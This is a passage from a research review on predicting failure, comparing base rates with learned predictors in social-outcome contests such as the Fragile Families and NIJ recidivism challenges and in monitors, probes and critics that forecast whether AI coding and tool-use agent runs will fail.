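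A contest also provides a better sample of complex models than a single product such as COMPAS, because dozens of teams compete to build the best model. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, argue that this design rules out overfitting as the explanation for a surprisingly good score and one researcher's lack of skill as the explanation for a surprisingly bad one.

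### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of US families with a child born around 2000. In 2017 its researchers had collected but not yet released the data from age 15, so they could run a contest with outcomes no outsider had seen. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been through an eviction, a layoff or job training.

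Teams got the outcomes for half the families to train their models. The organisers divided the other half into two sets. A public leaderboard showed how well each submission did on the first set, so a team that submitted often could tune its model to those families. The final scores therefore came from the second set, which the organisers did not use until the contest ended.

Salganik and colleagues scored the 160 teams by how much they reduced squared error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the training average. This is a skill score with the base rate as the reference. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. If 10% of families were evicted, for example, always predicting 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, and a skill of 0.05 would lower it only to 0.0855.

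The organisers also fitted a benchmark regression with four inputs. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The benchmark is a small learned predictor rather than a base-rate table, but its fourth input works much like the personal baselines that DeMasi and colleagues recommended. The comparison slightly overstates how well the best entries did, because the organisers picked each one out of 160 using the same families on which they reported its score.

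For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the actual results. Averaging the submissions therefore hardly improved accuracy. Nearly all the teams made large errors on the same cases, such as children with unusually high or low grades and families that had been evicted.

### Too few families or too little information?

Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024) describes two kinds of error that could explain these results. Irreducible error comes from variation that the records don't determine, and learning error comes from having too few cases. The Challenge had about six variables for every family with a known outcome, so learning error could have been large.

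*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of breakdown and interviews with 40 families. Interviewers spoke separately to the young person and the main caregiver and took a life history from birth, according to the course slides *Studying Social Inequality with Data Science*. The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Interviews with 40 families can reveal causes that a survey missed, but they can't measure how much of the error each cause produced.

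A Dutch contest in 2024 tested the effect of sample size more directly. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked teams to predict from data up to 2020 which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. In the first phase, 41 teams used a detailed survey, with 987 people for training and 395 for the final test. In the second, 12 teams used government registers covering the whole population, with about 4 million people for training.

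The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who had a child) with recall (the share of people who had a child that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Forecast | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | No such data |
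| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The best entries in both phases used boosted trees. On the registers, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on life histories scored 0.57, as did a fine-tuned language model. The winning register model's score almost stopped improving after about 100,000 training cases, so more data would not have helped it much.

Answers to questions about intentions accounted for most of what the survey models achieved. Only 38% of the entries beat a regression that used those answers alone. The best entry's interval, 0.68 to 0.83, lies above that regression's score of 0.64, but this entry was the best of 69 tested on only 395 people, so luck probably accounts for some of its lead. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the top models without the intentions data, performance dropped substantially.

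The large gap between the best entries and the regression on basic facts is harder to interpret, because several teams chose the cut-off that maximised their F1 score, whereas the baselines flagged people only when their estimated chance was at least 50%. In the invented example of 1,000 AI runs, the two-cell table would flag nothing and score 0 with a cut-off just above 50%. With a cut-off of 40%, the same forecasts would flag all the long tasks, giving a precision of 50%, a recall of 83% and an F1 of 0.625. A small model may therefore look much worse than it is when only the competing models' cut-offs are chosen to maximise F1.

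The two columns can't be compared directly either, because 22% of the survey sample had a child and 15% of the register sample did. Sivak and colleagues therefore linked the two sources and tested the best model from each phase on the same people. The register model's mean squared error was 0.03 higher than the survey model's, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.05, even though it was trained on data from about 4,000 times as many people.

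Even when dozens of teams in a contest find nothing more in the data, the data may lack variables that would improve prediction. If the organisers had run only the register phase, very different methods would all have scored about the same, and that might have looked like the limit of what anyone could predict. The survey showed that better prediction was possible with information the registers lacked.

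Chance didn't explain all the remaining error either. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in the simulated survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. That is well above the winner's 0.76, although the simulation left out the effects of chance on relationships, jobs and health.

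### The Georgia parole contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a contest that included base-rate tables among its baselines. The contest used records of more than 25,000 people Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Entrants could train their models on about 18,000 of these records, then forecast the chance that police would rearrest each of the other 7,807 people in the first year. In later rounds they forecast rearrest in the second and third years for people not yet rearrested.

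White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, compared the winners with tables of past rearrest rates by sex, race and age group. The scores for men were:

| Brier score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.164 |
| Best demographic table | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Best entry | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| Share of the table's error that the best entry removed | 9.5% | 17.3% | 9.5% |

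The learned predictors clearly won. The National Institute of Justice called the winners "substantially better" than the demographic tables, and with nearly 7,000 men, a first-year lead of 0.020 is far too large to be sampling error. The NIJ's analysis measured skill against a coin toss, which gives 0.16 for the first-year table and 0.24 for the winner. Measured against the overall rate, skill falls to 0.02 for the table and 0.12 for the winner. The table did well against a coin toss mainly because most people on parole avoid rearrest in a given year, which the overall rate already captures.

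The tables were a weak baseline, however, because they left out criminal history. Age and prior offences were enough to match COMPAS in Broward County, and the Georgia winners relied on similar information. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) found that age at release and gang affiliation were each among the five most important variables for 80% of the teams that reported on their first-year models. Prior felony arrests were among the top five for 70%. A table built from those three variables would have been a much better test, but the NIJ's comparison did not include one.

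Complexity added little once a model had the full set of variables. *Forecasting Recidivism* (Zopluoglu, 2022) reports the scores of several models from a team that finished third in the first year. For men, a penalised logistic regression scored 0.1920 on the hidden outcomes and the best boosted-tree model scored 0.1909. The regression achieved about 90% of the contest winner's improvement over the demographic table. It had 644 variables, but most described the person's area and contributed almost nothing. The best boosted-tree model used only variables the NIJ supplied.

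Porter and Mohler (2022), another winning team, reported a similar result in *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*. Linear regression, logistic regression and boosted trees all scored 0.192 on data the team had held out. When the team combined models for its entry, an equally weighted average of a few did better than fitted weights, which is consistent with Dawes's work on equal weighting. The National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* lists nine prize-winning scores for men in the first year, all between 0.1900 and 0.1922.

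White and colleagues concluded in 2025 that simpler methods had done practically as well as complex ones. They could not tell whether models with few variables would also have done as well, because the prizes gave entrants no reason to leave variables out.

### Leaks that a contest doesn't stop

Features can reveal the outcomes even when a contest hides them. Porter and Mohler noticed that police had never rearrested anyone in the training data whose employment information was missing, so they set the forecast to zero for the 274 people in the test data who were also missing it. If their model would otherwise have given those people the average second-year risk of 24%, this lowered its Brier score by about 0.003. That is more than the gap between first and ninth place among men in the first year, but a tenth of the second-year winner's lead over the table.

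A second possible leak affects all the later rounds. From the second year, entrants received data on drug tests, jobs and other activities during parole. These figures were averages over the whole supervision period, including months after the date from which entrants were meant to be forecasting. An arrest in month 14 could make someone lose their job, which would lower the employment figure that a model used to predict the arrest. Predicting an AI run's failure at the tenth step from the run's total length would be the same mistake. The winner's lead over the table grew in the second year and fell back in the third. The first-year results are more trustworthy because that round's test data contained none of these variables.

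Contests do prevent disputes over how entrants calculated their own scores, because the organiser computes them. After the NIJ released the outcomes, Lee and colleagues (2023) published a new analysis with a Brier score of 0.159 for men in the first year, far better than the winning 0.190. Wheeler, a member of one of the prize-winning teams, argues in a blog post that they miscalculated. When Wheeler replicated their method, its score was close to those of the other entries but not good enough for the leaderboard. This is one side's account of the dispute.

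### From a better score to a better decision

A lead in Brier score may still be too small to justify acting on the forecasts. Zopluoglu considered flagging everyone with a predicted first-year risk of at least 50%. His boosted-tree model would find 22.6% of the people whom police went on to rearrest, and 59% of its flags would be correct. In the test data, it would produce about 530 correct flags and 360 false alarms, and miss about 1,800 cases. The demographic tables would flag nobody at that cut-off. Zopluoglu called the models' AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.74 "mediocre at best" and said nobody should use the models for decisions about people's lives.

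Like the lending tournaments, all three contests drew their training and test cases from the same period, so they couldn't reveal drift. Wisconsin's education department used a predictor called the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it used more than 40 features to give schools a risk score for every student in grades six to nine. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) describes how the system searched through candidate models, selected some of the best and averaged them.

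Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe studied the system and found that its scores ranked students well, but that information about the school was enough to target help. An invented example shows how both can be true. Two schools have 100 students each, and 30 will drop out of the first and five out of the second. A forecast that uses only each school's past dropout rate has an AUROC of 0.72, even though it can't distinguish between classmates. If the state can pay for 100 places in a support programme, giving them all to the first school reaches 30 of the 35 future dropouts. Individual scores would reach more of them only if they could also identify the at-risk students within each school.

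Individual scores could matter more for a tutor who has time for only five students in a class. But the Wisconsin department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did with them. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether a student graduated because of the warning, even if the scores had been more accurate.

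## Replaying AI agent runs: the task's failure rate against the monitor

In the invented example of two schools, past dropout rates ranked students well overall but couldn't distinguish between classmates. Forecasts of AI failure can likewise rank runs well overall but fail to distinguish between runs of the same task. An AI agent fixing a software bug reads files, edits code and runs tests over dozens of turns. A monitor reads the record so far and estimates the chance that the run will fail, so that someone can stop it, restart it or step in. A forecast that reflects only the task's difficulty can't guide those decisions.

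### Two kinds of pairs

In some of the failure–success pairs behind an AUROC, both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the rest, the task, the model or both differ. If w is the share of pairs from the same task and model, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved the first nine times and the second once. A run-blind forecast gives every run its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs, of which 18 come from the same task. The forecast gives both runs in each of those 18 pairs the same score, so its within-task AUROC is 0.50. It ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, for a between-task AUROC of 0.988.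 The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

Adding tasks makes w smaller. With 250 tasks of each kind, only 0.07% of the pairs would come from the same task. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would then add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC if nothing else changed. A monitor that detected failing runs would also rank some between-task pairs better, so its pooled AUROC would rise by more. But nobody could tell from the pooled AUROC alone whether a monitor had detected failing runs or only hard tasks.

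### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Separating the two requires the same model to attempt each task several times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of such runs. Three cover software tasks, and the fourth, LiveClawBench, covers ten domains.

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Share of model–task combinations with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% |
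| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 | 134 | 6,834 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,000 | 41% and 35% |

The last column depends partly on how often each model tried each task. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. When q is 90%, that chance is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten.

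On many tasks, nearly every run has the same outcome. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. (An agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time, so the agent could probably solve some of those tasks occasionally.) *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, gave 12 models three attempts at each of 73 tasks. Only 30.6% of the model-task pairs had both a success and a failure. When most tasks are this one-sided, past failures on a task predict the outcome of the next attempt very well.

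To score each run, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the failure rate in the same model's other attempts at the task. This kept the run's own outcome out of its forecast. They compared that rate with monitors that read only the first few turns and used features such as message length, error messages, repetition and wording. They trained and tested the monitors on different tasks. The results for the SWE-agent runs were:

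| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, the monitor's within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, even though its pooled AUROC was at least 0.66. The task's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of 0.974.

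On LiveClawBench, a constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.243. A monitor that read the whole run scored 0.211, a skill of 0.13, while the task's failure rate scored 0.103, a skill of 0.58. Adding the monitor's forecast to the failure rate ranked the runs slightly better, raising the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, but left the Brier score at 0.103.

Including a run's own outcome in the task's failure rate leaks the answer, which inflates AUROC a lot when there are few attempts per task. Tau2-bench, a set of tool-use tasks outside coding, had four attempts for each combination of model and task. Across 18 groups of runs, the failure rate's median AUROC was 0.954 with the run's own outcome included and 0.855 without it.

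### Published monitors and hidden states

A weak monitor would make any base rate look good, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested systems that other researchers had built. They reconstructed Automata, which converts a run into a sequence of activities and predicts failure from the pattern. On complete SWE-agent runs, the reconstruction had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507. EarlyEval, a released system, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

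Some of the earlier results for Automata came from leakage. The original test evaluated it when runs were 25% complete, which can be known only after a run ends. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run available. Predicting from the run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

A model's internal state might also contain signs of trouble that the agent's transcript leaves out. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs through the two models in the last collection and recorded their hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then used a probe, a logistic regression on 2,048 of these numbers, to predict after one, three, five and ten turns whether a run would fail. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. A baseline that used only the run's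 length so far, in turns and text, beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC at all four points, but its within-task AUROC was at most 0.503.

Despite these results, the hidden states may contain some information about the run. The Laguna test was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* found a similar drop to near chance in a registered test on reasoning traces.

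Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with similar probes. They tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated online shop, and stopped a run if a probe predicted failure from the model's hidden states in any of the first six rounds. With thresholds meant to let 90% of successful runs finish, this saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens (fragments of text). The probes beat a monitor that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour.

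The savings are real whether the probes detected bad runs or hopeless tasks. But Ruan and colleagues measured accuracy over many tasks together, so their AUROCs don't separate the two. They tested the probes on tasks absent from training, which rules out memorisation of specific tasks, but the probes could still have detected hard types of task. If so, a team could save even more by not starting those tasks.

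### Later turns, weaker agents and stated confidence

Some of the evidence does favour monitors. In the SWE-agent table, within-task AUROC rises with the number of turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, so that short runs dropping out could not cause a rise, and within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

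Failures were also easier to detect in weaker agents. Among the 17 LiveClawBench models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If capability is the cause, a monitor that works on today's agent could become less useful when the agent is upgraded.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, designed a monitor for the later part of a run, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. Its training also used the number of the task's tests that the agent's unfinished code already passed, and comparisons between failed and successful runs of the same task. When set to stop about 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents. On the agent where it saved 20.4%, a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%. The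 step count alone therefore achieved more than half of the saving, but the monitor clearly improved on it.

An agent's own confidence is another possible signal. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely they were to have succeeded after they finished a task. Its Recall method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated similar confidence, and uses the share it got right as the forecast. That is a base rate, but a fitted model helps choose the reference class, which depends on the finished attempt as well as the task. A second method, XConf, averages this rate with a new estimate that the model gives after reading the past cases.

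To check whether these forecasts merely reflected difficulty, Zhang and colleagues compared only tasks that the same share of three other models had solved. The AUROCs under this restriction, averaged over four models, were:

| Forecast | All nine benchmarks | Three agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| XConf | 0.79 | 0.84 |

These figures are much higher than the within-task figures for early monitors, but they come from comparing different tasks of roughly equal difficulty rather than repeated attempts at one task. The difficulty score has only four possible values, and a task that three other models solved may still be hard for the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the record of past cases helps because it shows what is hard for that particular model. The forecasts also come after the attempt, too late to save tokens by stopping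 it, so they are better suited to deciding which finished work a person should check.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, compared attempts at the same task. He trained a small agent to state its chance of success at every step and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. On household tasks in the text simulator ALFWorld, four versions of the training raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set for it in advance. The agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail.

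Much of the improvement in its probabilities also came from learning the base rate. Over the same early steps, the untrained agent had a Brier score of 0.229, and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. Always forecasting the 20.1% success rate scores 0.161, so the trained agents' skill against that constant forecast was only 0.02 to 0.15. In a second text game, TextWorld, training did improve within-task AUROC over the first three steps, by 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13).

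### Spending a fixed number of tokens

A task's failure rate can still help people decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to compare this use with stopping runs early. At each step, a simulated policy picks an unsolved task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The simulation subtracts the run's tokens from the budget and uses its recorded outcome. The best policy is the one that has solved the most tasks when the tokens run out.

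The simplest allocation policy ranks tasks by a different model's success rate divided by the average number of tokens per run. Suppose one task has an 80% success rate and uses 100,000 tokens per run, while another has a 30% success rate and uses 50,000. The first task yields eight successes per million tokens and the second yields six, so the policy tries the first task sooner. A more elaborate policy, Thompson sampling, starts with the same success rates and updates them after every outcome.

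With 2 million tokens and 500 tasks, the results for Qwen were:

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Take tasks in turn | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling, starting from the other model's rates | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking by the other model's rates | 166.6 |
| Ranking by Qwen's own success rates, known in advance | 172.9 |

A fixed table of another model's results did almost as well as perfect knowledge of Qwen's success rates. This worked because the same tasks tended to be hard for both models, whose success rates had a correlation of 0.863. Base rates from the wrong reference class made results worse. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used rates from the SWE-agent runs to choose SWE-rebench tasks, Thompson sampling solved 46.1 tasks, compared with 52.5 when it started with no rates.

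The comparison with taking tasks in turn also exaggerates the value of failure rates. The other policies used each task's average cost, so some of their advantage came from choosing cheap tasks. Those averages came from the replayed runs, and a team starting new work wouldn't have them.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then added a monitor that could stop Laguna's runs after five turns. They tuned its threshold on 250 tasks and tested it on another 250. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but every interval included zero. Using the monitor without allocation solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation did, and no more than taking tasks in turn. The replay favored the monitor in one way, because the only penalty for stopping a run that would have succeeded was the tokens already used.

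A made-up example shows why stopping a run is hard to justify. Suppose an allocation policy has picked tasks that succeed 80% of the time. A full run uses one unit of budget, and the monitor gives its forecast after a quarter of that. Finishing the run would use another 0.75 units, which would produce 0.6 successes on average if the team used them for new runs instead. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the run's chance of success has fallen below 60%.

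Suppose the team sets the monitor to stop 10% of successful runs, and the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width. With a within-task AUROC of 0.55, the monitor would catch about 13% of the failures, and 75% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded, so the team would be better off without it. With an AUROC of 0.82, it would catch half the failures, and 44% of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

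Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of varying accuracy to find how accurate one must be for stopping runs to help in their data. On Laguna's runs, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million. A small budget probably leaves few failing runs to stop, because the policy uses it on tasks that rarely fail. These thresholds apply to these runs and budgets, and a live system could behave differently from a replay.

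Allocation can also work with signals from the attempt itself, as long as they measure difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* studied how strongly a model favours its top choices for the next token when it answers maths and science questions. One such measure had an AUROC of 0.801 for answers to different questions but only 0.583 for answers to the same question. Certainty early in an answer indicated how hard the question was, so the researchers used it to decide how many answers to generate, then used certainty near the end of each answer to weight its vote. This gave 79.5% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens than a plain majority vote among 256 answers, which gave 78.7%.

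### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

After an alarm, a team can stop the run, retry with the same model, or switch to another model. The best choice depends on why the run is failing. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes: the issue is too hard for most models, the model is weak in general, or the model usually solves the issue but this attempt went wrong. A retry with the same model is likely to work only in the third case.

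Shi and Assunção used 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each model had tried each issue only once, so they couldn't calculate a failure rate from repeated attempts. Instead, they measured an issue's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that failed it. Among runs still going at step 20, this difficulty measure predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the runs reached 0.62 to 0.63. The monitors were text classifiers that saw neither the issue description nor the model's name.

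The monitors had apparently learned to recognise signs of the weaker models. When two different models worked on the same issue, the monitors ranked the pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time if the weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded. They were right only 42% of the time if the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded. A monitor that detected failing runs should do better than chance in both cases.

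Shi and Assunção then tested whether a monitor improved predictions based on issue difficulty and the identity of the model. They had decided beforehand to count any change in AUROC within 0.02 as a tie. Adding one typical monitor changed AUROC by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000, and all 18 versions stayed within the margin. Because 99.66% of the pairs came from different issues, the test within issues is more informative about individual runs. In that test, the same monitor changed AUROC by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.002. This rules out a useful gain from this monitor, though a better one might still help.

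In an invented example from the same work, a model solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. In 1,000 runs, it fails 450 hard issues and 50 easy ones. Retrying the 450 hard failures fixes 45, the same number as retrying the 50 easy ones. A difficulty score flags the hard issues, so retries go to the failures they are least likely to fix.

A retry might fix many failures. In older data with at least four runs per issue from each of two Llama models, differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Some of that 42% may be chance that no monitor could predict, but a retry can also succeed by chance.

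How a team restarts the agent also matters. Wang and colleagues used a more sensitive version of their monitor, set to stop about 25% of successful runs, and gave each stopped task a new attempt. Starting from scratch raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could see the stopped run's code edits and choose whether to use them, the share rose to 71.8%. Both results used the same alarms, so nearly all the gain came from making the earlier edits available.

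Switching models is less promising than it looks. In Shi and Assunção's data, the best model solved 76.8% of the issues, and at least one of the seven solved 86.8%. That 10-point gap doesn't show that different models suit different issues, because it was no larger than in simulations in which the models ranked in the same order on every issue. A gap can arise by chance, since two models that solve 70% and 60% of issues at random would together solve 88%, and running the better one twice would solve 91%. In the real data, 45% of the failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved.

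Giving every failed issue to a fixed second model added 6.9 points, but that assumes someone can identify every failure. It also allows a second attempt at each failed issue, so the gain is weak evidence for choosing a different model for each issue.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A monitor can also interrupt a run without ending it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a small language model that predicts after each action whether the agent will fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, but that figure pools different tasks and agents, so the critic may have scored well partly by recognising hard tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

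The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, under the best of four versions of this intervention. HotPotQA questions require several facts, and GAIA contains tasks for general assistants.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

The GAIA results come from only 30 tasks, but the drop for MiniMax on HotPotQA is far larger than the variation between repeated tests. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first or second step, when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it. Simple rules for when to interrupt did about as well as the critic. On HotPotQA, Qwen solved 57% of tasks without interruptions, 54% with the critic at its best threshold, and 53% under a rule that allowed interruptions only after the fifth step.

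Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. The agent's failure rate without help is p. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task trial of Qwen on ALFWorld, the recovery rate r was about 12% and the disruption rate d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for interruptions to help. It failed 89% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. For an agent that failed only 30% of the time, the same r and d would mean a loss of about 36 points.

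So the base rate of failure can determine whether to use a monitor, even an accurate one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, though a team would need a way to tell which result was better.

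### Tasks without a history

The task's failure rate predicted failure so well in these replays because earlier outcomes were available for every task. The AUROC of 0.945 required other attempts by the same model, and the AUROC of 0.92 required results from 16 other models. Many tasks in ordinary work are new, and people usually have no reason to repeat a task after one attempt succeeds. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from only the issue's text and the name of its code repository, the pooled AUROC was 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench.

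The monitors did better than that after five turns, with pooled AUROCs of 0.686 and at least 0.66. A monitor may therefore be useful as an early measure of a new task's difficulty, even if it can't distinguish bad runs from good ones.

Good labels can replace a record of a task's past runs. LiveClawBench sorts its tasks into three difficulty tiers, in which agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of the time. A predictor that used only the tier and the subject area had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, which was 0.134 higher than a monitor that read the run. But the people who built the tasks also assigned the tiers, and a company's incoming work has no such labels.

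## Predicting failure on tasks the AI has not tried

A task that no AI has attempted has no failure rate of its own, so its base rate must come from a broader class of tasks. A learned predictor should therefore have its best chance of beating base rates on new tasks, where it can use signs of difficulty in the task's description and is not compared with failure rates from repeated runs.

### Ability and difficulty

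Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. When researchers apply it to AI, agents are the test-takers and tasks are the questions. The simplest version is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A program can estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce a record of which agents solved which tasks. An agent with an ability of 1 then has a 73% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1 and a 27% chance if it is 2. These estimates help when different agents have tried different tasks. If only weak agents have tried a task, its raw failure rate overstates how often a strong agent would fail.

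A new task has no past results from which to estimate its difficulty. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the difficulty of coding tasks with known results, then trained a regression to predict difficulty from numerical descriptions of the tasks. One description was an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. The other was a set of 15 grades from a language model, on points such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. Both could draw on the problem statement and the correct solution, and the grades also covered the tests and the existing code.

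They tested the predictions on tasks left out of the training data, using four benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro is a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, GSO asks agents to make programs faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 involves work at a command line. The AUROCs were:

| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
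| Grades from the problem statement only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Embedding and grades combined | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Difficulty fitted to the actual results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The combined features clearly beat the agent's average on every benchmark. They closed 54% of the gap between that baseline and the last row on SWE-bench Verified, and 30% to 41% on the other benchmarks. The last row uses the outcomes, so no real forecast could reach it.

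The 0.841 figure depends on having the correct solution, which benchmark builders have but a company with a new bug doesn't, so using the solution would be leakage in the company's case. The 0.786 from the problem statement alone is closer to what the company could achieve, but is only 0.068 above the baseline. On GSO, predictions from the problem statement were slightly worse than the baseline.

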